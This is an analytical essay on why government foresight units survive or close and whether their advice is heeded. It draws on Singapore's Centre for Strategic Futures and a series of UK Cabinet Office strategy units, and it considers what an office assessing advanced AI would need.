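# How governments keep foresight units alive and heeded, and what an advanced-AI assessment office would need

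## What foresight units do, and why surviving and being heeded are different problems

A foresight unit is a body inside or attached to government that studies developments years or decades ahead and advises on them. Its subject can be almost anything large and slow to change, such as an ageing population, the energy supply, a rival's army or a new technology. Some units sit at the centre of government, meaning the offices that serve the head of government and the cabinet as a whole, as Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures does. Others sit in a single ministry, in parliament (Finland's Committee for the Future) or in an institute with its own money.

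*Government Foresight Programs Around the World*, a directory by the futurist Ross Dawson last updated in September 2026, lists 79 foresight bodies in 52 countries. Thirty-nine are teams inside the executive; the rest are parliamentary bodies, commissioners for future generations, funded institutes and intergovernmental organisations. The count is generous because it includes whole planning ministries, and Dawson notes that one Colombian entry is a general planning office with the Spanish word for foresight added to its name. Eighteen of the 39 executive teams date from 2020 or later, so nearly half have yet to go through many changes of government.

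Founding a foresight unit is easier than keeping it alive and heeded. Some units close when a new leader arrives, and others carry on for decades with little effect on what their governments do. Any office that tries to judge, over a span of years, where advanced AI is heading will face the same problems. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. *Thinking About Tomorrow*, the handbook of Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, already urges practitioners to make AI a subject of foresight in its own right. The record of the older units is probably the closest evidence there is on how to build such an office.

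### What a unit produces, and for whom

A foresight unit's visible product is usually a report. The Finnish Prime Minister's Office produces a Government Report on the Future each term, and the US National Intelligence Council publishes *Global Trends* between a presidential election and the inauguration, when an incoming team has time to read it. The audience varies with the remit. The OECD's *Stand-alone advisory capability between policy areas providing methodological support* distinguishes bodies that help set the government's priorities from those that circulate analysis of global trends, help ministries with methods, or advise politicians on future issues.

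Foresight practitioners tend to play down the importance of reports. In the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study for the UK's Government Office for Science, one describes them as a very limited part of the work. The rest consists of workshops, training and help with other people's plans. Singapore's ministries ask the Centre for Strategic Futures, for example, whether a current plan would hold up under different conditions, or how a sector that has just been caught off guard can avoid being surprised again.

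Ordinary forecasting extends a known pattern, which works well for predicting next quarter's electricity demand. Foresight is for cases where the pattern itself may break, so it uses different methods.

Horizon scanning is the routine search for early signs of developments that policy has not yet taken into account. *Foresight*, the Centre for Strategic Futures' glossary for Singapore's civil servants, describes one exercise in which staff began with more than 300 ideas from experts, academics and other agencies. They asked whether each would surprise the institutions concerned, what evidence supported it and how much it would matter for public policy, and ended with 48 issues. The ideas need not be new, since an old trend may speed up or two familiar ones may combine.

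Scenario planning means writing several different plausible futures and testing policies against each. Planners first separate what is nearly fixed (China's ageing, in the glossary's example) from what could go several ways (China's growth), and build the scenarios around the uncertain forces. The Centre for Strategic Futures illustrates the test with an imaginary policy that deals with 95% of a problem today. The policy stays the same in every scenario, but in one it mitigates only 60% of the problem, and in another it has created perverse incentives. The test is useful because it shows where in each scenario the policy stops working, so officials know what to watch for.

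Net assessment is the long-range comparison of a country's military position with that of its rivals. It covers training, doctrine and cost as well as numbers of weapons, and it uses trends on both sides to judge which way the balance is moving. During the Cold War the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment compared American and Soviet forces in this way, and it repeatedly asked how heavily the Soviet military burdened the Soviet economy.

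### Two outcomes that come apart

A unit survives if it keeps its function, staff and budget largely intact, even if its name changes. Singapore's Horizon Scanning Centre, for example, kept scanning after it became the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning Programme Office. A unit that keeps its name but loses everyone who did the work has not survived. A unit is heeded if decision-makers use its work in a way that outsiders can trace in decisions, budgets or published replies. Some units both survive and are heeded, some manage only one, and some manage neither.

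| | Heeded | Little heeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives** | Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, whose projects, by its own account, feed into long-term masterplans and policy reviews | Finland's Committee for the Future, in place since 1993 in a country where foresight has limited influence on decisions |
| **Closed** | The US Office of Technology Assessment, whose studies congressional committees used until Congress stopped its funding in 1995 | The UK Central Policy Review Staff in its last years, before Margaret Thatcher abolished it in 1983 |

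Each placement is open to argument. The evidence on Finland comes from the Long-term governance hub's *Towards Long-Term Governance*, a white paper based on workshops and interviews with people in the Finnish foresight system. It covers the whole system, of which the committee is one part, and finds an "impact gap" in which institutions are strong and expertise is wide, but little of that expertise is carried into policy. A unit can also move between cells, as the British one did.

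Surviving and being heeded are different problems because different people control them. Whoever controls the organisation chart and the budget decides whether a unit survives, perhaps once in several years. Whether it is heeded depends on dozens of ministers and officials, each at the time they have a decision to make. Dawson's classification suggests that the two goals may also conflict. Executive units reach the people currently making decisions, but a leader can close them without legislation. Funded institutes can last for decades but have no direct part in decisions. Parliamentary bodies can examine the executive independently but can only make recommendations. The conflict looks real, although the classification is one futurist's and he has not measured anything.

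### Why both are hard

The benefits of foresight work arrive late. If a unit persuades a government to prepare for a shortage twenty years off, the minister who paid for the preparation will have left office long before it proves useful, and her successor has no reason to credit the unit. A success may also go unnoticed because the shortage never happens.

Everyday pressures also work against foresight. Officials told the School of International Futures that they knew they ought to think long-term, but that political pressure for quick results was usually stronger. Questions that cut across ministries are neglected most, because it is often unclear who is responsible for them. Crises can increase or reduce interest in foresight. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some of the governments studied wanted far more of it and others cut back. Many foresight exercises had warned of a pandemic, but governments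 did not act on the warning or keep their attention on it. Urgent work can also displace foresight within the unit itself. One workshop participant complained that people load a unit with other tasks until the foresight stops.

Foresight units make enemies because a claim about 2045 often implies that a current policy, backed by a minister and a department, is mistaken. The Centre for Strategic Futures warns its own civil servants that people usually react by questioning the source, or by attributing an awkward finding about public sentiment to a vocal minority. Foresight is also easier to doubt because it relies on narrative and weak signals, while officials are used to numbers.

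Almost nobody outside government will defend a foresight unit. Patients protest when a hospital is cut, but the people who gain from good foresight may be children or not yet born, and they do not know which office helped them. The unit's only constituency is therefore its own users. George (2025) argues in *Embedding Strategic Foresight into Strategic Planning and Management* that a practice which stops being relevant to its users in government is often the first to go when budgets shrink. If he is right, a unit that nobody heeds is likely to be cut eventually unless something else protects it, such as a statute.

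### How researchers judge whether a unit is heeded

The most common method is to ask people. Cox, Swift and Rhisiart (2015), in *Success factors for achieving policy impact in foresight studies*, reviewed the international literature for the EU's workplace-safety agency and interviewed fifteen experts. They found that foresight had stronger effects on how governments make policy (new networks, longer-term thinking, wider participation) than on the resulting policies, partly because many other things shape a policy. They also found little evidence from people who use foresight. The main flaw of interviews in this field is that most respondents produce or commission foresight, so they have reason to think well of it. Even a frank user may not remember where an idea came from.

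A second approach is to count recommendations and report the share that government accepted. This share is easy to collect and compare, but it favours units that recommend what ministers already plan to do. Suppose a unit makes twenty recommendations, eighteen of which were already in ministers' plans, and ministers accept those eighteen. It scores 90%. Another unit makes ten unwelcome recommendations and ministers accept two, one of which raises the pension age. It scores 20%, although it changed policy and the first unit did not. Counting only the advice that ministers had not already intended to follow would reverse the ranking, to none out of two against two out of ten, but that requires a record of what ministers wanted beforehand, and such records seldom exist. A government can also accept a proposal and never carry it out. Much foresight work, such as scenarios, contains no recommendations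 to count.

Researchers can instead look for traces in budgets, laws and strategy documents. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Standing Panel News* describes this approach at the US Coast Guard, whose Evergreen programme uses scenarios to identify needs that the service has not yet put into words. Its leaders mapped how far those needs turned up in strategy documents, and then when and how they appeared in concrete decisions. This is much better evidence than a testimonial. It can show that a need appeared in a document after Evergreen identified it, but not that Evergreen was the cause, because the need may have reached the document by another route. Tracing also misses advice given in conversation and bad projects that ministers quietly dropped.

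National outcomes are the weakest evidence of foresight's value. The School of International Futures cites Singapore's fast recovery from the global financial crisis as a sign of that value. But Singapore also had large fiscal reserves to spend, and one country's recovery cannot show which of its many advantages caused it. The School concedes in the same study that it is much harder to show that a piece of foresight directly caused a particular policy change than to show that officials appreciated it.

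One response is to lower the standard of proof from attribution (the unit caused this decision) to contribution (the unit helped bring it about). The Association of Professional Futurists points out that evaluators of advocacy campaigns have faced the same problem and spent some twenty years developing methods for it. Contribution is a fairer test but also an easier one to pass, so it matters who applies it, and in this field it is often advocates of foresight. Cox and colleagues list measuring impact among their success factors on the grounds that it increases the perceived value of foresight.

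### The design features

Governments and their advisers have tried a fairly stable set of remedies. Each is meant to help foresight units in a specific way, either to survive or to be heeded, and occasionally to do both.

- Placement at the centre of government should bring the unit's work to ministers before they have settled a question.
- Direct access to one leader should let unwelcome findings arrive without ministries softening them on the way up.
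- A home in parliament should put the unit beyond the reach of a prime minister who would like to close it.
- A statute makes the unit a statutory body, which only another act of the legislature can formally abolish.
- A duty to respond obliges government to answer the unit's advice in public, usually by a deadline and with reasons for any rejection.
- Mandated periodic reviews should bring distant questions back on fixed dates, whoever holds office.
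- Links to the budget should give ministries a reason to use foresight when they ask for money.
- Staff rotation and networks should fill the ministries with people who know the unit and can use what it produces.
- The choice between a temporary commission, which reports on one subject and dissolves, and a standing office, which has permanent staff and no end date, trades a burst of attention against the ability to keep watching and correct earlier judgements.

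People who design a remedy sometimes know that it addresses only part of the problem. New Zealand now requires its departments to publish long-term briefings. A 2019 cabinet paper, quoted in the McGuinness Institute's *Measuring the Impact of Foresight on Public Policy* (2021), predicted that the requirement would correct the low priority of long-term thinking but would not directly give officials the ability to do it.

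The School of International Futures goes further, arguing that no single feature is sufficient and that no country has every feature on the School's longer list. That may well be true, but it is hard to test because of how researchers choose their cases. The School picked its eight countries partly for how active and influential their foresight already appeared, and George drew his 27 recommendations from four bodies that were all still operating. A feature that thriving units share may have been just as common among units that closed, so the closed units deserve as much attention as Singapore's.

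## Placement beside the prime minister: Singapore

Singapore's government has written scenarios since the late 1980s, and since 1995 it has done so from the Prime Minister's Office. The Centre for Strategic Futures does this work today. It is a standard example of a foresight unit that lasted because it was close to power, though its history only partly supports that explanation.

### Four homes in thirty years

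In the 1980s Peter Ho, then a deputy secretary in the Ministry of Defence, wrote a paper suggesting that scenario planning be borrowed from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. He recounts this in *Conversations for the Future* (2011), an official history from the Public Service Division. The method suited the ministry, which has to look 10 to 15 years ahead when it buys equipment. Its new Scenario Planning Branch wrote mainly about security. The government began trying the method more widely in 1991 and adopted it for long-term policy in 1993. Officials learned it from Shell's planners in London and from the Global Business Network, a consultancy whose members, apart from the Singapore government, were companies.

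In 1995 the government moved the function into the Prime Minister's Office and set up a Scenario Planning Office. Kuah (2013), in *Foresight and Policy*, argues that the move made a wider agenda almost inevitable. He was a strategist at the centre when he wrote, but the first national scenarios, published in 1997, support his argument. While preparing them, the planners found that decision-makers followed geopolitics and the economy closely but paid less attention to national identity and community ties, so they wrote about identity. The government also began to require ministries to review their strategies against the scenarios, so ministries had to spend time on the office's work.

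In 2003 the office became the Strategic Policy Office, a name that reflected its new duties. Its staff now set up teams from several agencies to follow up on issues the scenarios had raised, and worked with the Ministry of Finance to combine long-term planning and budgeting in one cycle.

By then officials had begun to doubt the method. A national scenario exercise took about two years and left little room for updates. Ho was uneasy that the exercises had not anticipated the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the SARS epidemic of 2003. In 2004 the government launched the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, built around software that helps analysts search for weak signals of coming shocks, and put it in the National Security Coordination Secretariat. Singapore now had two foresight centres, one for national security and one for everything else.

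A critical essay on Singapore's scenario planning from RSPRC, a research centre at National Taiwan University, gives a different account of 2001. According to the essay, the scenario team was already trying to convince officials that terrorism was a likely future when the attacks happened. If that is right, the planners had seen the danger but officials had not accepted it, and better scanning would not have fixed that. The Public Service Division takes a similar view. It found that officials were still not fully adept at anticipating the future after years of workshops and top-level sponsorship, and it blames human cognition, complexity and poor incentives more than the tools.

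The Centre for Strategic Futures dates from early 2009. Officials first developed the idea inside the national security machinery, as the Centre for Strategic Anticipation, then placed the centre within the Strategic Policy Office. It was meant to draw together the scenarios, the scanning programme and a government-wide register of risks. It would also serve as a think tank on subjects nobody else was watching, with no policies of its own to run.

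On 1 July 2015 the centre moved from the Public Service Division, which also looks after personnel and leadership training, to the Strategy Group, a new part of the Prime Minister's Office that coordinates planning across ministries. There it joined the officials who set priorities for the whole government. The centre had belonged to the Prime Minister's Office from the start, although the OECD's *The Centre for Strategic Futures in Singapore* dates that link to the 2015 move.

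Through all these moves, the planners have continued to produce national scenarios every three to five years and train other officials in the method. The centre's mandate did not change in 2015, and Ho has been involved throughout.

### How a finding travels

The centre sits beside the prime minister but reports to the Head of the Civil Service, as Ho explained in *Revealed*, a 2019 GovInsider interview. A board of permanent secretaries, the senior officials who run the ministries, advises it. The scenario team interviews ministers at the start about the changes they expect, and presents drafts to key decision-makers along the way. Official accounts are much vaguer about what happens after that, particularly how often a finding reaches cabinet as a paper for decision.

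Foresight may reach policy most directly when it shares a director with planning. According to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Who We Are*, Charlene Han directs both the Futures team and the Strategic Planning team, which identifies national priorities and aligns the ministries' work with them. She therefore organises the planning round and also oversees the people looking for what it has missed.

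Most of the centre's research has no outside client. Agencies ask for workshops, but the staff largely choose their own topics, and Ho said they avoid only subjects they know the government is already examining. They find many of their topics through regular horizon scanning for what the centre calls "emerging strategic issues".

The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Conversations for the Future* continues the official history to 2017 and describes how this search changed. The first round, in 2009, took six months and produced 50 issues. The second, in 2013, took 18 months because the staff consulted more agencies. Senior officials then ranked its 49 issues by impact, likelihood and surprise. This process was too slow, so the centre switched to smaller batches every quarter. In the latest cycle the sequel covers, staff found 40 issues, judged 18 both important and surprising, and commissioned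 deeper studies of nine.

Before sending an issue up the hierarchy, the staff test it on officials who know the field, over lunches, by email and at informal gatherings of the government's futurists. They drop it if the responsible agency is already dealing with it. When they finish work on an issue, they present it to the Strategic Futures Network, a group of deputy secretaries that meets every few months, and pass it to the agencies concerned.

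Asking senior officials to rank issues by how much they would surprise senior officials is circular, because they will not vote for an issue that falls in a blind spot they all share. The centre recognises this problem and keeps monitoring the issues that were not chosen.

The Public Service Division describes the Centre for Strategic Futures as a think tank within government that may take up important questions before they become pressing. Borrowing a phrase from Shell's scenario team, it calls the centre "tolerated but not embraced" by everyone else. *Foresight for Governance in Singapore* (2019), a set of slides the centre presented, puts the number of staff working on futures at nine. Ho told GovInsider that a bigger unit could consider more problems but risked becoming part of the bureaucracy and losing its freedom to study matters that are not urgent.

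With a staff of nine, the centre can cover the whole government only by borrowing people from other agencies. More than 80 officers from those agencies helped to research the scenarios it completed in the mid-2010s, and some officials join the centre temporarily. The centre reported in 2019 that its staff had since taken more than 8,000 officers through the scenarios, about 2,000 of them through a role-playing game in which players compete for scarce opportunities in three versions of Singapore in 2035. These figures measure how many officers the centre reached, but not whether the scenarios influenced policy.

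The move to the Strategy Group probably made it harder for the Centre for Strategic Futures to stay detached. The Centre writes that its mandate requires some independence from the current preoccupations of policy units, but it also counts a "heightened sensitivity to the concerns of the day" among the benefits of the move. Planners who know what worries ministers this year will find it easier to get a hearing, but they will also be tempted to keep to those subjects. The Public Service Division acknowledges that a planner who describes a radically different future risks a reputation for subversion, and so has a real incentive to make the scenarios more palatable.

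### From "Hotel Singapore" to policy

The 1997 scenarios are the best project to follow from topic to policy, because the government described them in public and twenty years of events have followed. The planners had noticed in interviews how little attention identity was getting, and they wrote two scenarios about it. In "Hotel Singapore" the country is rich and cosmopolitan, and its citizens feel no more attached to it than guests do to a hotel. In "A Home Divided" people identify strongly with their own communities and only weakly with the nation. Ministries then had to review their strategies against both.

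The evidence that the scenarios influenced policy is weak. The Centre for Strategic Futures writes that they informed policy thinking, and gives as its example the national body for volunteering and philanthropy that the government "eventually" set up. It cites no cabinet paper, budget line or ministerial speech linking the two. Many governments promote volunteering without writing scenarios first. The claim is plausible, since encouraging people to take part in their communities is an obvious answer to the "Hotel Singapore" scenario, but the evidence shows only that the body came after the scenarios and was consistent with them.

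More recent examples have a shorter chain from paper to policy. In its 2019 slides, the centre credited an issue paper on genetic tests sold directly to consumers with prompting the health ministry to explore a stronger, mandatory moratorium on insurers' use of genetic information. It also reported that a paper on "faker news" led the law ministry to make sure that legislation on misinformation would take account of advances in audio and video editing. The first claim is only that the ministry was prompted to explore a change, not that it made one. The second is more specific and so easier to check against a statute, but lawyers drafting such a law in 2019 would probably have learned of doctored video without the paper. Judging the centre's influence also requires knowing how many papers led nowhere. The centre listed three as "on the back-burner" at the time, including one on growing loneliness.

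Better evidence may not exist outside the government's files, partly because the centre, as Ho told GovInsider, never takes credit for a policy. This is a sensible way to keep the goodwill of ministries, which are more likely to adopt an idea they can present as their own, but it also removes the evidence an outsider would look for.

RSPRC's strongest complaint is secrecy. The government introduced the 1997 scenarios to the public, but it no longer publishes its scenarios. It has released cards describing the 18 trends behind the 2035 set, but not the stories built on them or the strategies that followed. RSPRC quotes Kenneth Paul Tan, of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, who says the exercise is confined to "a technocratic elite". It also argues that civil society has almost no part in the national scenarios, and that public dialogues such as Our Singapore Conversation, in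 2012 and 2013, produced no policies that anyone can clearly trace to them.

RSPRC's case on results is weaker. It points to low wages and high inequality as signs that the planning favours the economy over society. In 2019 the lowest wage under the government's scheme for low-paid workers was S$1,120 a month, below the minimum wage in every Western European country. But ministers can read an excellent scenario about inequality and still prefer low wages, so the figure reflects their priorities more than the planners' work. A speech to parliament offers more telling evidence. In it, a departing member quoted a 30-year-old man who said that Singapore felt more and more like a six-star hotel, perfect for those who could pay. If many citizens agree, the planners saw the problem early and the government did not prevent it. That would be consistent with the planning having real influence on a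 volunteering scheme but very little on immigration or wages.

The OECD is much more positive, attributing the centre's impact "in no small part" to its central position, which brings access to the top of government and legitimacy with other agencies. This is a reasonable account of how placement should work, but the OECD's note gives no example of a decision that placement changed and does not compare the centre with a unit placed elsewhere.

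### Its work on AI

The Centre for Strategic Futures took up AI early. It studied the effect of automation on Singapore's workforce, and its *Foresight 2015* (2015) presents that project as an example of working with other agencies to turn research into strategy. In 2016 it began a series of discussions on the ethics and governance of AI. In 2018 it held a workshop on AI and risk with two University of Cambridge research centres, one that studies existential risk and one that studies the long-term prospects of machine intelligence.

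Its published work since 2025 is slight by comparison. Its recent handbook, *Thinking About Tomorrow*, has two pages on AI, mostly about how foresight staff should use it. It recommends AI for summarising, explaining unfamiliar subjects, finding weak points in an argument and suggesting possibilities that people would not think of. It warns that careless use can erode the staff's own skills, and that AI cannot supply an organisation's values or priorities. It does not assess where advanced AI is heading. The Centre for Strategic Futures is still active, and the theme of its *Futures Conversation 2026* (2026) is a "K-shaped world". It may have written a good deal about AI for officials only, but outsiders cannot tell because it does not publish its scenarios.

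### Why it has lasted

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959. Since the Scenario Planning Office opened, the country has changed prime minister twice, in 2004 and 2024, both times to a successor the party had prepared, so the planners have never faced a new governing party with reasons to dismantle what its predecessor built. Britain's Central Policy Review Staff, which also sat at the centre of government, survived a change of governing party in 1974, but Margaret Thatcher closed it in 1983, four years after the next change. Singapore's record therefore cannot show whether a place beside the prime minister protects a unit from a new governing party.

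Long rule may also make foresight more valuable to the rulers, because a party that expects to be in office in twenty years can hope to benefit from what it prepares now. Ho is less sure of this, and told GovInsider that there is no political credit for avoiding problems. Security of tenure also doesn't give a government a reason to want foresight in the first place. Singaporean officials usually explain the demand by the country's vulnerability, since a small state with few natural resources cannot absorb many large mistakes. In his foreword to the centre's tenth-anniversary publication, Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, listed achievements that he attributed to the foresight of the country's leaders, including moving the airport to Changi and reclaiming land from the sea. Some of these projects were under way before the Ministry of Defence wrote its first scenario, so the habit of long-term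 planning seems to have led to the unit more than the reverse.

Singapore's small, close-knit senior civil service also helps protect the centre. The people who use a foresight unit's work are usually not the ones who decide whether it survives, but in Singapore the two groups overlap heavily. Permanent secretaries sit on the centre's board, give interviews for its scenarios and lead the teams that follow them up, and the centre reports to the head of the civil service. A unit is much safer when its users have a say over its budget. The arrangement would be hard to copy in a larger government, where the heads of ministries may barely know one another.

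Compared with all this, the unit's placement explains rather little about its survival. The function has moved between a defence ministry, a scenario office, a personnel division and a strategy group, and it survived every move. Placement does seem to explain the unit's reach. An office under the prime minister could tell the health ministry to review its strategy, which a branch of the defence ministry could hardly have done. A country where parties alternate in power could gain the same reach by copying this placement, but that might not protect its unit when the government changes.

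Ho proposed the method in the 1980s and went on to run the Ministry of Defence, conceive the horizon-scanning programme and hold the top post in national security coordination. He founded the centre in 2009 while Head of the Civil Service, then retired the following year and became its senior adviser. The unit's strongest advocate therefore spent two decades rising towards the job with the most power to protect it. Other senior officials also supported the unit, according to the Public Service Division. Peter Ong, who succeeded Ho as head of the service, chaired the centre's advisory board, and the centre moved into the Strategy Group five years after Ho retired. This is some evidence that the unit did not depend on one man, but it is not decisive, because the centre still lists Ho as senior adviser and nobody yet knows how it would fare without him.

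## Placement at the centre without protection: the UK's strategy units

British governments have also put long-term thinkers close to the prime minister, usually in the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the cabinet. None of the strategy and horizon-scanning units they set up there between 1971 and 2013 appears to be operating today. But a futures team has kept going since the 1990s in the Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser from inside an ordinary ministry. Britain is a harder test of placement than Singapore because its governing party changes.

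### The Central Policy Review Staff

Edward Heath's Conservative government promised better policy analysis in a 1970 white paper and within months set up the Central Policy Review Staff, soon nicknamed the Think Tank. According to the National Archives' *Central Policy Review Staff*, a catalogue of its files, the white paper was its only formal guide. The unit had no legal basis and no terms of reference, so its first director, Lord Rothschild, was largely free to decide what it was for. Rothschild, a scientist, had run research at Royal Dutch Shell, the company whose scenarios Singapore later borrowed. He gathered some 15 to 20 advisers, about half of them civil servants and the rest mostly from business and the universities.

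Rothschild's staff worked for the cabinet collectively. A minister who brings a proposal to cabinet has her department's case for it, and her colleagues have briefs from officials defending their own budgets and territory. Often no minister has advice on whether the proposal is good for the government as a whole. The staff provided that advice in a collective brief, a short paper that went to every minister taking part. They also gave strategy presentations, for which the cabinet set aside its normal business. They compared what the government was doing with what it had set out to do, and warned of trouble ahead. They also carried out longer studies and helped with Programme Analysis and Review, Heath's system for re-examining spending programmes. *Inside the Think Tank*, an unofficial history quoted by The Critic, describes the aim as giving ministers a chance to think about problems early.

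The unit easily survived its first change of governing party. In March 1974 the new Labour prime minister, Harold Wilson, told the Commons that it would keep the same functions and that Rothschild would stay, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of parliament. Wilson had also just set up a Policy Unit in 10 Downing Street to advise him personally, and a Conservative MP immediately asked how the two would divide the work. The Policy Unit eventually took the older unit's place.

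Margaret Thatcher inherited the Central Policy Review Staff in 1979 and kept it for four years. In September 1982 it gave the cabinet a paper on how to reduce public spending in the long run. According to the Sunday Post's report on the released government files, the paper proposed replacing free universal healthcare with compulsory private insurance, charging for education, no longer raising benefits with inflation, and making deep defence cuts. The staff wrote that for most people the healthcare change would amount to abolishing the National Health Service. Ministers revolted, and *The Economist* then obtained the paper and published its contents. The opposition accused the Conservatives of planning to dismantle the welfare state, and in October Thatcher had to promise her party conference that the health service was safe.

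The leak made a set of options look like a plan, which ministers then had to disown in public. They also learned that asking the unit a radical question could damage them. Thatcher seems to have minded the proposals much less than her colleagues did, since the Sunday Post reported that she continued to pursue them in private.

It is less clear that the leak killed the unit. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Government machinery* (2013), a list of papers from Thatcher's private office, shows that her circle had begun complaining before the leak. On 2 September her economic adviser, Alan Walters, wrote that virtually all the unit's ideas on unemployment had appeared before and lacked precision. In October Thatcher was unhappy with its proposals on trade unions and pensions and critical of its report on state monopolies. In November she wrote, "For what they are doing, they have far too many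 staff." These complaints concern the unit's quality and size, but the list gives only one-line summaries of much longer documents, and embarrassment over the leak may have made Thatcher quicker to find fault with later reports.

She had a point about size. According to the annual costs she gave parliament, in Hansard (1983), the unit cost £1.04 million in 1978–79, at 1983 prices, and £788,000 the following year, which was mostly her first in office. By 1982–83 it cost £1.11 million, the most in its history. She announced the closure in June 1983, within weeks of winning a second election by a landslide, and the staff disbanded at the end of July with hardly any protest.

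Thatcher publicly explained that others now did the unit's job. Departments had their own long-term planning units, the Cabinet Office secretariat did more to prepare issues for ministers, special advisers now gave general advice, and she had a Policy Unit. But a department's planners work for that department, and special advisers work for their own minister. None of them was responsible for telling the whole cabinet that its policies did not fit together. Cabinet Office officials had noticed this gap. In November 1982, one who was looking for new tasks for the unit wrote that there ought to be a central capacity to judge between one programme and another.

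Some of the staff moved to the Policy Unit, according to the History of Government blog's *Filling the hole in the centre* (2024). The unit's chief scientist stayed in the Cabinet Office and became its chief scientific adviser.

### The Strategy Unit

For the next fifteen years the centre had no comparable body. *Strategy Unit RIP*, the Institute for Government think tank's obituary for the unit, was written by a former member of John Major's Policy Unit. Eight people there shadowed all of domestic policy and spent their time on day-to-day firefighting. The Cabinet Office coordinated departments but could not make them change position. *Strategy Unit RIP* describes a meeting on lone parents where every official had instructions not to give up any of their department's territory.

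Tony Blair's government set up the Performance and Innovation Unit in the Cabinet Office in 1998 to work on problems that crossed departments. After the 2001 election Blair added a Forward Strategy Unit, which worked more privately for him. In mid-2002 the government merged the two with a policy studies team to form the Strategy Unit. It was far bigger than Rothschild's unit, with about 90 staff and running costs of just under £7 million in 2002–03, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2003). Its projects at the time included alcohol abuse, the costs and benefits of genetically modified crops, and the prospects of ethnic minorities in the labour market.

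Its director, Geoff Mulgan, cited mid-1990s Britain as an example of government short-termism in his slides for a 2003 talk, *Horizon scanning and the future*. Ministers had cut public capital spending sharply and funded programmes a year at a time, which made planning very difficult.

The Strategy Unit survived the 2007 handover from Tony Blair to Gordon Brown, who belonged to the same party. In February 2008 it published an assessment of long-term challenges, from family change to climate, that the Cabinet Office (2008) called the most in-depth yet produced by government. Public Finance's *Ministers urged to take a long-term view* (2007) reported the Commons public administration committee's conclusion that the unit had done much to improve long-term planning. The committee also found that many departmental initiatives were still short-term and that departments needed more say.

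David Cameron's coalition took office in May 2010. According to a New Statesman account of a later Institute for Government report, officials offered him the Strategy Unit, but he had no issues for it to work on, and his government disbanded it after six months. By then it was down to a few dozen civil servants. Global Dashboard's *Cameron to abolish Prime Minister’s Strategy Unit* (2010) cited a *Financial Times* story that some of them would join the Policy Unit and the rest would go to the deputy prime minister, Nick Clegg. The unit's director went to run the Office for Civil Society, which was responsible for Cameron's plans for volunteering.

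In the same year the Cabinet Office also scrapped the Strategic Horizons Unit, a separate team of about four staff that scanned for security risks. The Cabinet Office had rebuilt the capability by 2013. Ross (2013) wrote in *Civil servants have built a telescope*, an editorial in a magazine for officials, that closing a horizon-scanning team had shown a remarkable lack of foresight.

### Scanning with a staff of two

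Sir Jeremy Heywood, who became cabinet secretary in 2012, asked Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, to review the government's horizon scanning. In the Cabinet Office's *Review of cross-government horizon scanning* (2012), Day wrote that none of the earlier attempts had achieved "enduring success". He found plenty of good analysts but little connection between their work and government decisions. The analysts often chose their own topics without knowing what the work was for, and produced long papers that rarely spelled out policy implications. He noted that scanning by a single department tended to have more effect than scanning across government, because somebody in the department had asked for it.

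Day proposed a hierarchy of committees. Groups of officials from several departments and outside experts, which he called communities of interest, would do the analysis. A group of directors would challenge their analysis each quarter, and a few permanent secretaries under Heywood would decide three times a year how to respond. A secretariat of three or four people in the Cabinet Office would run the process, with posts funded from existing budgets. The government accepted the plan in full and launched the Horizon Scanning Programme in July 2013.

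Six months later Heywood and the minister responsible, Oliver Letwin, gave evidence to MPs, which the Science and Technology Committee published as *Government Horizon Scanning* (2014). The programme had about two full-time staff in the Cabinet Office, and Letwin was determined not to build a large team. He had just taken over from another minister and had met Heywood about the programme once. The permanent secretaries had begun with subjects such as emerging technologies and young people's social attitudes. The plan was to publish common scenarios for each subject, and every department would then work out whether it needed to change anything. Letwin thought that most of his cabinet colleagues knew of the programme, approved of it and gave it little further attention. Heywood said that if it proved too theoretical after a couple of years, "we will quietly pack up and move on".

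In UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014), the committee harshly criticised the programme for filling its new bodies entirely with civil servants and making little use of the Government Office for Science. The criticism came a little late, since the Cabinet Office secretariat had merged in March with that office's Horizon Scanning Centre, which had coordinated scanning across departments since the mid-2000s. In December 2014 the joint team published papers from the programme's first year. In January 2016, Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) described the team as supporting the cabinet secretary, but after that it disappears from public view. The government doesn't seem to have announced a closure. Heywood, who remained cabinet secretary until 2018, may have done what he told the committee he would do.

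### The centre since 2025

Prime ministers have kept rearranging the centre of government. Keir Starmer created a Mission Delivery Unit in the Cabinet Office to pursue five long-term missions. Civil Service World's *From missions to milestones* recounts how the missions gave way to six milestones and then to three priorities. In 2025 he moved the work into Downing Street under a new minister.

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July 2026, went much further. He merged 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office to form an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The new office contains an AI Taskforce, which sets the government's overall strategy on AI. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has also moved to the centre. The taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary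 and the AI minister, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026). Its chair, Lord Vallance, is a former chief scientific adviser. Its announced aims are growth, wider use of AI and better public services, and ministers cite the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, a temporary body with a single job, as their model. In September Burnham's government added three more taskforces, on the cost of living, public control of essential services and community renewal. None of the new bodies has a published remit to look ten or more years ahead.

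### What closes a unit

| Unit | Dates | Size | Main sponsor | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Policy Review Staff | 1971–1983 | 15 to 20 advisers | Heath | Thatcher closed it and relied on her Policy Unit |
| Performance and Innovation Unit | 1998–2002 | Project teams, partly on loan | Blair | Merger into the Strategy Unit |
| Forward Strategy Unit | 2001–2002 | Small team | Blair | Merger into the Strategy Unit |
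| Strategy Unit | 2002–2010 | About 90 in 2003, a few dozen by 2010 | Blair, then Brown | Cameron's government divided up its staff |
| Strategic Horizons Unit | Late 2000s–2010 | About 4 | Cabinet Office | Closure |
| Horizon Scanning Centre | Mid-2000s–2014 | Small team | Chief scientific adviser | Merger with the Cabinet Office secretariat |
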